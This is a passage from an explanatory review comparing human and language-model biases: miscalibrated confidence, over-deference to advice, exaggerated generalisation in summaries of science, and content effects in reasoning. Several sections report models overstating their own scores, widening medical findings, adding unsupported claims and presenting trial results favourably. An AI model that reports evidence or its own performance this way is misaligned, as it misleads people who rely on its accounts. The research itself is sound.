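Michael and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. They registered their analysis plan in advance, gave each model six sets of questions, and asked for a probability with every answer. They report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Their results for each model imply lower averages, about 81% and 72%, if every question counts equally, but the gap is nine points either way.

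The table shows the average over the 11 models for each set, calculated from those lists.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25.4 |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 68.9% | 52.1% | +16.8 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10.4 |
| Predicting lifespans | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7.2 |
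| Science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 |

For the supplied answers, "accuracy" is just the share that were true. The researchers made about half of these answers false and told each model that all of them were its own.

As with people, the models were overconfident where accuracy was low and underconfident where it was high. But accuracy does not explain everything, because the models were much less overconfident on lifespans than on logic puzzles, even though they did slightly worse on lifespans. One likely reason is that the difficulty of a lifespan question is easy to see, since predicting a death to within one year is harder than predicting it to within 20. A model that has made a mistake in a logic puzzle may have no sign of it.

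The average for the logic puzzles combines two different groups. Four models solved about 96% of the puzzles and were 94% confident. The other seven solved 37% and were still 78% confident. People show a similar pattern, the Dunning-Kruger effect, when they estimate their rank in a group. In Dorst's illustration, people at the 20th percentile place themselves at the 50th, and people at the 50th place themselves at the 60th.

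### Predicting lifespans

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed the lifespan questions, called LifeEval, to vary only difficulty. A typical question asks for a guess at the age at death of an American man who lived to at least 25, and for the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions change the person's sex, the minimum age or the margin, which can be one, five, 10 or 20 years.

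The correct probability comes from a life table, which gives the chance of dying at each age. Suppose a woman has reached 90 and has a 20% chance of dying at that age. If she survives, her chance of dying is 25% at 91, and if she survives again, it is 30% at 92. A guess of 91 with a margin of one year covers all three ages, so its probability of being right is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 58%.

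A well-calibrated model would state 58%. The researchers calculated this figure from US Social Security Administration tables. They scored each guess by its probability rather than by when a particular person died, so luck did not affect the scores.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the probability was 92.0%. Between these results, confidence rose by about 0.56 points for each point of probability. If the relationship is linear, confidence equals probability at about 66%, and the models are overconfident below that level and underconfident above it.

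Michael and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as one minus the probability of the best possible guess, and measured how much overconfidence rose as difficulty increased. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence rose by an average of about 1.7 points in the five reasoning models (a slope of 0.168) and 7.3 points in the six chat models (a slope of 0.732).

The two groups' guesses were almost equally good. On average, the reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right and the chat models' guesses had a 52.8% chance, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The groups differed mainly in their confidence, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. But their slopes overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, while Claude Sonnet 4, classed as a reasoning model, had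 a slope of 0.327.

Some models may have seen the life tables in training. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in half of those from OpenAI's o3, and in none from Claude Haiku 3. The hard-easy effect remained among answers with no such evidence. However, o3 had only 36 of these answers, and its slope on them rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of recalling the tables and still had a slope of about 0.18, so recall cannot explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

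### How a weak signal produces the hard-easy effect

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in judgment can make the same person appear both overconfident and underconfident. Michael and colleagues similarly explain the hard-easy effect as regression to the mean. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier.

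Suppose half the questions in a test are hard and half are easy, and a woman has a 60% chance of answering a hard one correctly and a 90% chance with an easy one. She judges correctly whether a question is hard or easy 80% of the time. When a question seems easy, her chance of being right is 84% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%), and when it seems hard, her chance is 66%. If she states these figures as her confidence, she is perfectly calibrated, because her confidence matches how often she is right.

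An experimenter who sorts the same answers by the questions' actual difficulty will still find a hard-easy effect. The answerer's confidence averages 69.6% on the hard questions, where her accuracy is 60%, and 80.4% on the easy ones, where her accuracy is 90%. Her only limitation is that she can't always tell which questions are hard.

A reasoner that completely ignores difficulty shows an even stronger effect. A machine programmed to add "80% sure" to every answer would be 30 points overconfident on questions it got right half the time and 15 points underconfident on questions it got right 95% of the time. If it always made the best possible guess on LifeEval, its slope would be exactly 1. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this pattern, with a slope of 0.996 and average confidence of 79.8%.

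Any confidence signal that responds too little to difficulty will produce a hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and shrinks or reverses on easy ones. On the shared-constraint account, this happens because people and models have imperfect information about their own accuracy. On the copying account, models may have learned to state the levels of confidence that people usually state. On the training account, training may reward high stated confidence regardless of the question. Since all three accounts predict a hard-easy effect, finding one in both people and models is weak evidence for any of them.

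The LifeEval results are harder to explain by missing information alone. Estimating how widely ages at death are spread takes more knowledge than guessing the most likely age. But the question states the margin, and it takes no special knowledge to see that a guess is much less likely to be right within one year than within 20. Something else must have kept the chat models' confidence from falling further as the margin narrowed.

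### Rational reasoners who look overconfident

Psychologists often treat poor calibration as a sign of irrationality. Dorst objects that even a perfectly rational person would show a hard-easy effect. Normally, if we learn that it was rational for someone to be 80% sure of an answer, we should be 80% sure of it too. But an experimenter who has marked the test knows how many answers were right, which the person did not know when she answered. If the score was unusually low, the experimenter should expect fewer than 80% of the answers she was 80% sure of to be right, even if the person's confidence was rational.

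Dorst estimated the size of this effect with a simulation. He imagined a woman who can read a coin's exact chance of landing heads from its markings. The chances range from 50% to 100%, and she always predicts heads and states the coin's chance as her confidence. Across all the tests, she was perfectly calibrated. But on tests where 90% of her predictions were right, her average confidence was 77%, and on tests where 60% were right, it was 72.7%. She could see that the low-scoring tests had more weakly biased coins, but she couldn't foresee the bad luck that also lowered her scores.

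In Dorst's city study, people's confidence tracked accuracy less closely than the simulation of a perfectly rational person predicted. This gap was smaller than the gap from perfect calibration, and adding random error to the simulated judgments removed most of it. But even with this error, the simulation seldom produced scores as low as the 45.2% people got on the hard pairs. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had scores of 51.5% or less.

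Another version allowed for evidence that was misleading about the whole subject, as when someone has learned geography from an outdated textbook. It fitted the results well, but Dorst realised only after seeing them that this version suited the test, and he advises caution.

His argument applies to models when researchers sort trivia questions by how many the models got right. A model trained on misleading text about a subject could get many related questions wrong without reasoning badly. But luck and sorting cannot explain the effect on LifeEval, where the researchers fixed the difficulty in advance and scored probabilities instead of outcomes. Noise in the models' judgments could still explain the effect.

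Dorst's argument also makes it harder to compare people with models. In the city study, people's confidence rose by only about 0.2 points for each point of accuracy, compared with 0.56 for the models on LifeEval. But Dorst sorted the city questions by how people had scored on them, which makes people's confidence seem less responsive to difficulty than it is. The difference therefore may not mean that models respond more to difficulty than people do.

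### Do models notice difficulty as well as people do?

A closer comparison suggests that model overconfidence differs from human overconfidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to answer science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The questions came in groups of ten, as in Moore and Healy's study of people. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, but their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet reported about the same confidence regardless of their accuracy. Xu and colleagues could not obtain Moore and Healy's original questions, so the people and the models took different tests.

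GPT-4o, the third model, also took two sets of 100 questions that required written answers. When it answered the questions and then estimated its score, its average estimate was 78% for both sets, although it got 74% of one set right and 36% of the other. Xu and colleagues then asked it to estimate, without answering the questions, how many it could get right. Its estimates were 75% for the easier set and 25% for the harder one.

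GPT-4o could evidently tell the hard questions from the easy ones, but its usual confidence reports did not reflect this, so missing information does not fully explain its overconfidence on the harder set. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, though they do not know how. Separating the two tasks also lowered the other models' confidence, but GPT-4o showed the clearest gain in sensitivity. The method can cause underconfidence on easy questions.

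People may also be better at judging how they have done. In Cash and colleagues' sketch-guessing task, people estimated their scores almost exactly on average, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's estimates were far too high. Unlike Gemini's estimates, people's took account of how they had done. This result concerns one model from mid-2024, but the error is far larger than a general tendency to round up or sound positive would produce.

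### Confidence as a way of speaking

Chat models share the human preference for stating confidence in round numbers, and reasoning models show it less strongly. On LifeEval, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3 and the smaller Llama model always gave a multiple of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 18.0% of its reports, which suggests no preference, since about one in five whole percentages is a multiple of five. Yet it used only multiples of five when it judged the supplied answers.

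The preference for round numbers affects the confidence a model reports, not the probabilities it computes. Michael and colleagues also recorded the probabilities that three of the models assigned internally to their chosen answers, and fewer than 1% of these were multiples of five. Models probably copied the habit of rounding from people. But rounding 84% to 85% barely affects overconfidence, so a model could copy how people state numbers without copying their overconfidence.

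Models also seem to adopt each language's conventions for expressing certainty. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o and two Llama models thousands of exam questions in five languages and told them to include a phrase expressing how certain they were. In GPT-4o's Japanese answers, 59% of these phrases expressed weak certainty, as in "I think". In its Mandarin answers, 80% expressed strong certainty, compared with 42% in English. Earlier studies found that Japanese speakers tend to hedge and that Mandarin speakers use more emphatic phrases.

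GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions was 77% in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the contrast. Copying could explain it, because a model that copies would express confidence the way the people who wrote its training text do. But the prompts included sample phrases that speakers of each language had supplied. If the "certain" phrases were weaker in Japanese than in Mandarin, the models may have picked up part of the difference from the samples instead of from their training.

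Stated confidence can also change with the character a model adopts. Xu and colleagues told their three models to answer as an expert in the subject, as a layman, or as a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as experts than as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet also stated lower confidence when they played women than when they played men, while GPT-4o showed almost no difference. The models probably learned these stereotypes from human text.

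People might also sound less sure when playing a layman, but Xu and colleagues did not test people. Their experiment also doesn't show whether models overrate themselves compared with others, as people do on easy tasks. Moore and Healy's participants estimated the scores of other people who had taken a real quiz. The "layman" in Xu and colleagues' experiment was the same model with the same knowledge, so when it reported lower confidence, it misjudged its own accuracy rather than someone else's.

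### Holding on to an answer and giving it up

People often become more confident in an option after choosing it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested models for this *choice-supportive bias* with a method that would be impossible with people. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. When the researchers asked again, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", so the model had no memory of its choice.

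The second prompt could also contain advice for or against the first answer, presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the tested model gave its answer, rescaled to match its actual accuracy on such questions.

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in it by about 21 points. The model was not just repeating what it saw, because when researchers showed it a wrong answer to a simple question about which of two numbers was even, it corrected the answer about three-quarters of the time. The bias towards its first answer also disappeared when the researchers said that the answer came from a different model. Other studies have found that people likewise favour an option more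 when they believe they chose it.

Kumaran and colleagues take this similarity as evidence of a computational strategy that people and machines share. They cite a theory that committing to one option spares a person the effort of keeping every possibility in mind. But copying could also explain the result. In conversation, people tend to defend their own statements more than other people's. A model that has learned to continue such conversations would also stick more firmly to answers it was told were its own.

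Gemma's response to disagreement was less like a person's. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%,

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by 2.58 times as much as the rule allows, on average. In this example, a change of that size would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice changed its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

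Gemma even followed advice that was no better than a coin toss. When an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions disagreed with its hidden answer, Gemma changed that answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was at least 77%. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice.

People usually show the opposite tendency, *confirmation bias*, and give more weight to information that supports their choice. Kumaran and colleagues did not give people the same task, so this contrast relies on other experiments. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to defer to others, and they propose repeating the test on models without this training. But deference alone would not explain why supporting advice had so little extra effect. Answer probabilities are also not a straightforward measure of belief, so a large fall in an answer's probability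 could mean that the model has learned to give way rather than stopped believing its answer.

### Differences between models

These direct comparisons with people tested models from 2025 or earlier, since replaced by newer systems. In the 2026 audit described earlier, OpenAI's system had a wider gap between confidence and accuracy than the average Michael and colleagues found, while Anthropic's was nearly calibrated in one condition. The audit did not test people on the same questions, so it cannot show whether newer models' errors are more or less like human ones.

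The hard-easy effect also varied widely among the 11 models tested on LifeEval, with slopes ranging from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. All of these models had learned from large amounts of human text, and their guesses were almost equally good, so neither human text nor missing information can explain this range by itself. The models differ in size, training and how long they reason before answering, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

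## Does model over-generalisation match the human kind?

Over-generalisation is harder to measure than overconfidence, because someone first has to decide how wide a conclusion the evidence allows.

### How far a few examples reach

In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths offered one standard, the *size principle*. When examples fit both a narrow category and a broad one, the narrow category deserves more weight, and its advantage grows with every further example that fits both. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. A program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 by a hidden rule, and the first three are 2, 16 and 4. The rule might be "even numbers", which covers 50 numbers, or "powers of two", which covers seven.

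If the program picks at random among the numbers that fit its rule, then

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ,

where n is the number of examples. The probability is zero if any example breaks the rule. After the number 2 alone, the evidence favours powers of two by 50 to 7, or about 7 to 1. After all three numbers it favours them by about 364 to 1, which is 50/7 multiplied by itself three times. Suppose a player began by thinking the two rules equally likely. She should give the number 12, which is even but not a power of two, a 12% chance of fitting the rule after one example and a 0.3% chance after three.

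The principle depends on where the examples come from. Suppose doctors give a new drug to patients of all ages, and the first 20 who recover are all children. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the drug worked equally well for everyone, which suggests that it works mainly in children. If the doctors had given the drug only to children, the same recoveries would not show whether it works in adults. Clinical trials resemble the second case because researchers choose whom to enrol, so an all-American trial is no evidence that a treatment fails elsewhere.

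People's judgments broadly follow the size principle. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports support for it across varied datasets. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared five language models with earlier answers from 606 people in the number game, where players saw one to four numbers and judged whether other numbers would also fit. As people saw more numbers, their answers matched the narrowest possible rule more closely, though less closely than they would have if people had followed the formula.

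Given the same plain question, the models mostly did no better than random answering. Llama 3 8B said "yes" to 85% of the numbers, while people did so for 24%. The broadest rules in the study cover only half the numbers, so even a model using one of them should have said "yes" about half the time. Much of the excess therefore looks like a bias towards answering "yes".

GPT-4o could do the relevant arithmetic almost perfectly but failed to use it. When the researchers listed each number's properties before asking the question, its answers closely matched people's. Prompts with two worked examples had a similar effect. This is similar to Moore's theory of overprecision, in which people become less confident when reminded of the alternatives. Reasoning models might narrow their conclusions without help because they can list the possible rules before answering, but Padmanabhan and colleagues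 did not test any.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Medical findings have no such known set of rules, so Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

Two researchers labelled each text "generalised" if it stated a result as a generic claim, put it in the present tense or turned it into advice, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, labelled 100 of the texts and largely agreed with the first two.

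Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries of these abstracts were generalised. Its last two columns cover summaries produced when the models were simply asked to summarise, and show how many were generalised when the abstract was not, and the reverse.

| Model | Generalised after a plain request | Generalised after a request to avoid inaccuracies | Restricted abstracts widened (of 80) | Generalised abstracts narrowed (of 20) |
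|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 | 14 | 3 |

A model that changed the wording carelessly but without bias would still widen more abstracts than it narrowed, because restricted abstracts outnumbered generalised ones four to one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this description, as it widened 17.5% of the restricted abstracts and narrowed 15% of the generalised ones. LLaMA 3.3 widened 89% and narrowed 10%, so it had a strong bias towards broader claims.

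Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models over-generalised and that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the six, produced almost the same number of generalised summaries as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they count among the other four. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 also misses the stricter significance threshold of 0.025 that they set for this analysis.

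Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (the probability that one occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't). The odds ratio was 1.90, with a 95% interval of 1.11 to 3.26. The models had the same training and source texts with or without this instruction, so missing information cannot explain the increase. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested this idea. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant effect overall.

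Models were also less likely to generalise when they chose words less randomly. At temperature 0, which makes a model stick to its most probable words, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at temperature 0.7. If the models had copied a dominant human habit of widening claims, the habit should have survived at temperature 0, as a mistake shared by most of the chess players would have in the experiment described earlier. Most of it did not survive, although only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0.

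### Models against expert summarizers

Peters and Chin-Yee also used human-written summaries of 100 medical articles from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new research for other experts. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize the same articles, and labelled all the summaries by the same criteria.

The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio between how often the models and humans generalised is smaller than this odds ratio. If 30% of the human summaries had been generalised, for instance, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the human rate.

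The human summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles. Their odds ratio was about 1.35, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.4. The experts may have widened claims somewhat, but the data don't establish that they did.

These results suggest that models and people do not over-generalise to the same degree. The experts also had to condense a long article into a short text, but their summaries did not clearly contain more general claims. The need to be brief therefore cannot fully explain the models' behaviour. The models also differed greatly from one another. Compared with the human summaries, the odds ratio for general claims was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison did not include the Claude models, which stayed closest to the abstracts.

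However, expert medical writers may be the wrong people to compare with models. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate. Leading medical journals also commonly report results in the past tense, so a writer who follows that convention avoids the present tense, one of the three markers of a generalised conclusion, whatever she believes about the finding.

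The figures for the abstracts show how much such conventions matter. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were generalised. Only 20 of these were medical, so the other 88 came from the 100 abstracts in the general science journals. Generalisation was about as common in those 100 abstracts as in LLaMA 3.3's medical summaries.

When given a plain request, the four older models hardly widened the claims in the general science abstracts. By subtraction, 83 to 91 of each model's 100 summaries were generalised, compared with 88 of the originals. Three of the models did widen the claims in the medical abstracts, producing 34 to 51 generalised summaries compared with 20 generalised originals, while Claude 2 produced 19. The science abstracts left little room for widening, but the pattern also suggests that some models describe medical results in the style of general science writing. Copying would explain this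 well, since people write in that style, even though the medical authors had avoided it. The prediction objective would also explain it well, since it biased GPT-4 towards familiar wording in the cipher experiments.

Human authors also state their claims more strongly in some parts of a paper than in others. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), in some fields a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. A model that learned to summarize from abstracts could have learned to leave out the reservations that authors keep for later in the paper. But this cannot explain why a model's summary is broader than the abstract it was given. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters observes that the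 models introduced problematic generalisations when they summarized many texts that had none.

Peters and Chin-Yee favour the explanation that models over-generalise because raters reward confident, widely applicable answers. If so, they reason, models still in development should over-generalise less, and they cite ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a research preview. It produced fewer generalised summaries than ChatGPT-4o. But it is only one model, and OpenAI had already trained it to act as an assistant, so a test on base models would be more informative.

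### How people and models read generic statements

The most common change in the models' summaries was from a quantified claim to a generic. Generics are easy to misuse because they tolerate exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "Birds fly" seems true despite penguins, and that linguists have struggled to say which exceptions a generic allows. Yet people tend to take a new generic to apply to almost every member of the group. So a scientist can write "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" with some people in mind, and a reader can take it to mean nearly everyone.

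People confuse generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", with universal statements. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg found in 2011 that many people accept "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't. Allaway and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models also conflate the two. People and models seem to share this error, but a model could have picked it up from people who write "all" when they mean "most".

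In 2019, DeJesus and colleagues found that psychologists often used generics to report their results, even when their samples were too small or unrepresentative to justify them. Readers in the same research judged findings to be broader and more important when they were written as generics than when they were written in the past tense. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, extended this comparison to models. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the same questions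 50 times.

Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The study's hypothesis was that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

So far the models look like exaggerated lay readers, but the effect of tense doesn't fit that pattern. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. Relative to laypeople's ratings, the models' ratings shifted the other way, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek. For the models, the past tense limited a claim less, and may not have limited it at all. A model that treats "statins reduced" and "statins reduce" as equally broad may not keep the past tense in a summary. This could explain some of the over-generalisation that Peters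 and Chin-Yee found, though showing it would require an experiment on the same model.

The models also rated the conclusions as more credible than people did. On another five-point scale, ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings for generics were more than one point higher than laypeople's. *Generics in science communication* suggests that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate them.

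The models' wording preferences cast some doubt on that. Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a significant result of medium size. Among people, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and one of its replies included the warning that hedging could "dilute the message" for non-experts. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, much as people did, although it had rated generics as even broader than ChatGPT-5 had. So a model that interprets generics broadly does not always prefer to write them. ChatGPT-5's reason would fit training that rewards useful and confident answers, but a model's explanation of its choice is poor evidence of what caused it.

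High ratings may also be correct. DeepSeek often justified its answers by citing other findings or a scientific consensus. Any one trial supplies only a small part of the evidence about statins, and someone who knows the rest can reasonably apply the conclusion to people outside the trial. The psychologists may have rated how far one study could support the claim, while the models rated whether the claim was true. The summaries are ambiguous in the same way, because a model that writes "statins reduce" may be using accurate knowledge from other sources.

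### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the summary experiment on models released in 2026, but the nearest studies measure related errors. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarised records of clinical trials for several kinds of reader, and researchers scored the summaries on six qualities. The models did worst on unsupported claims, because all three regularly added statements that nobody could trace to the record. They also tended to present trial results in a favourable light. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily broad, so these scores don't show how often the models over-generalised.

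*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms, GPT-5 answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response included the facts that there were no randomized trials and that all the data were observational. Medical researchers do something similar when they draw wide conclusions from a sample that they know came from one country.

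Another comparison found no clear gap between models and human experts. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summarising a consensus document about rehabilitation after knee injuries, with a limit of 300 words per summary. Such a document consists largely of general recommendations, so a summary of it has less room to widen the claims than a summary of a single trial report.

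### The past-tense debate

Researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether a neural network that makes a human mistake does so for the same reason people do. The mistake they debated was over-applying a rule, as children do when they say "goed". Many children first say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped because accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then recovers.

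In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses without an explicit rule such as "add -ed". Training adjusted the connections between the sounds of a verb and the sounds of its past tense when the output was wrong. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* recounts that the network's errors during training broadly followed the children's U-shaped curve. Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence against the view that people rely on unconscious rules.

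The network's training examples contained only correct past tenses, so it could not have copied the error. A likely alternative is that children and the network both learn from the statistics of the verbs they encounter, which would be a shared constraint.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince rejected this explanation in 1988. They traced the curve to the order of the network's training examples. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then suddenly added several hundred more, most of them regular. With ten verbs, the network could learn each past tense separately. The new regular verbs then strengthened the connections that produce "-ed" so much that the network also added "-ed" to verbs like "go". With further training, it produced the correct irregular forms again. The mix of verbs children hear does not change so abruptly, so their curve must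 have some other cause.

The network also did poorly on verbs it had not seen, giving a wrong or ambiguous past tense for 37 of 86 test verbs (43%). A network that fails this often may be making some of the errors children make along with many that no child would. Because a curve summarises many answers, researchers who saw only that the network's curve matched the children's would have missed such a difference.

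In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Kirov and Cotterell trained a modern network on English past tenses and argued that its performance invalidated many of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. It did much better than the original network on real verbs that it had not seen in training. But accuracy on real verbs doesn't show that a network generalises as people do. A harder test uses invented verbs, whose past tenses neither people nor networks can have memorised. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) describes how Prasada and Pinker used such verbs in 1993 to compare people with the original network.

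*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which defends traditional linguistic theory against claims made for language models, argues that networks have failed for four decades to reproduce children's pattern of errors. The paper is partisan, but its claim is compatible with Kirov and Cotterell's result, because a network can give more correct answers without its mistakes becoming more like human ones.

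The same caution applies to the rise in over-generalisation from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, or from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers changed the training data, model size and post-training between these versions, and any of these changes could have caused the rise. Pinker and Prince could find the cause of the 1986 curve because Rumelhart and McClelland had published the order of their training examples. Developers of commercial models seldom publish enough about their training for anyone to trace a trend to its cause in this way.

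## Do models and people fail on the same reasoning problems?

The past-tense debate showed that learners with similar learning curves can make different mistakes. On reasoning problems, models might make the same kind of error as people but much more or less often, or equally often but on different problems. Researchers have to compare the errors problem by problem to find out whether they match.

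### Believable conclusions and the four-card problem

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. Many people accept that some students therefore write essays. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", far fewer accept the conclusion. Both arguments have the same form and are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors may not be students. This is a *content effect*, a change in how well someone reasons when the subject matter changes but the logical form does not.

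In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested for the effect in people and in five models from Google and OpenAI, all since replaced. They wrote new arguments so that the models could not have memorised the answers. People and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched prior beliefs. The models tended to misjudge the same arguments that people often misjudged, even among arguments of the same type. They were also less confident about arguments that people took longer to judge.

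The match was weaker on a problem that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. People must decide which cards they need to turn over to check that every card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is the D and the 7, because only a D paired with another number would break the rule. Most people choose the D but are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They often do better when the rule is familiar. For example, the rule might be that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, with cards that show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

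Lampinen and colleagues had people and models choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People as a group did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on familiar rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models also did better on familiar rules, but the large models were generally more accurate than people.

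Models and people also gave different wrong answers. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, or both letters, or both numbers. Models more often chose the F together with a number. This contrast depends partly on the scoring. The researchers adjusted each answer's probability to account for how likely the model was to give that answer regardless of the question. Without this adjustment, the models' mistakes sometimes looked more like people's.

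Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in models. Models may copy the faulty inferences that people write down. Alternatively, they may favour believable conclusions because this bias helps them predict text, most of which is believable, just as it helps people reason about familiar situations. Post-training is a less likely origin, because the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 2 behaved much like PaLM 2-L, which had no instruction tuning.

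### Soup, stew and a stove

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on 433 short problems about everyday events and directions. In one problem, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove. Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Overall, people chose the expected answer 71% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%.

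The table shows eight of the 11 kinds of problem. The last column gives the average log odds that Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, assigned to the expected answer. A positive figure means the model favoured that answer.

| Kind of problem | People's accuracy | Gemma's log odds |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
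| "In front of" or "behind" a distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it is | 70% | −1.0 |
| "In front of" or "behind" a nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass directions, distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
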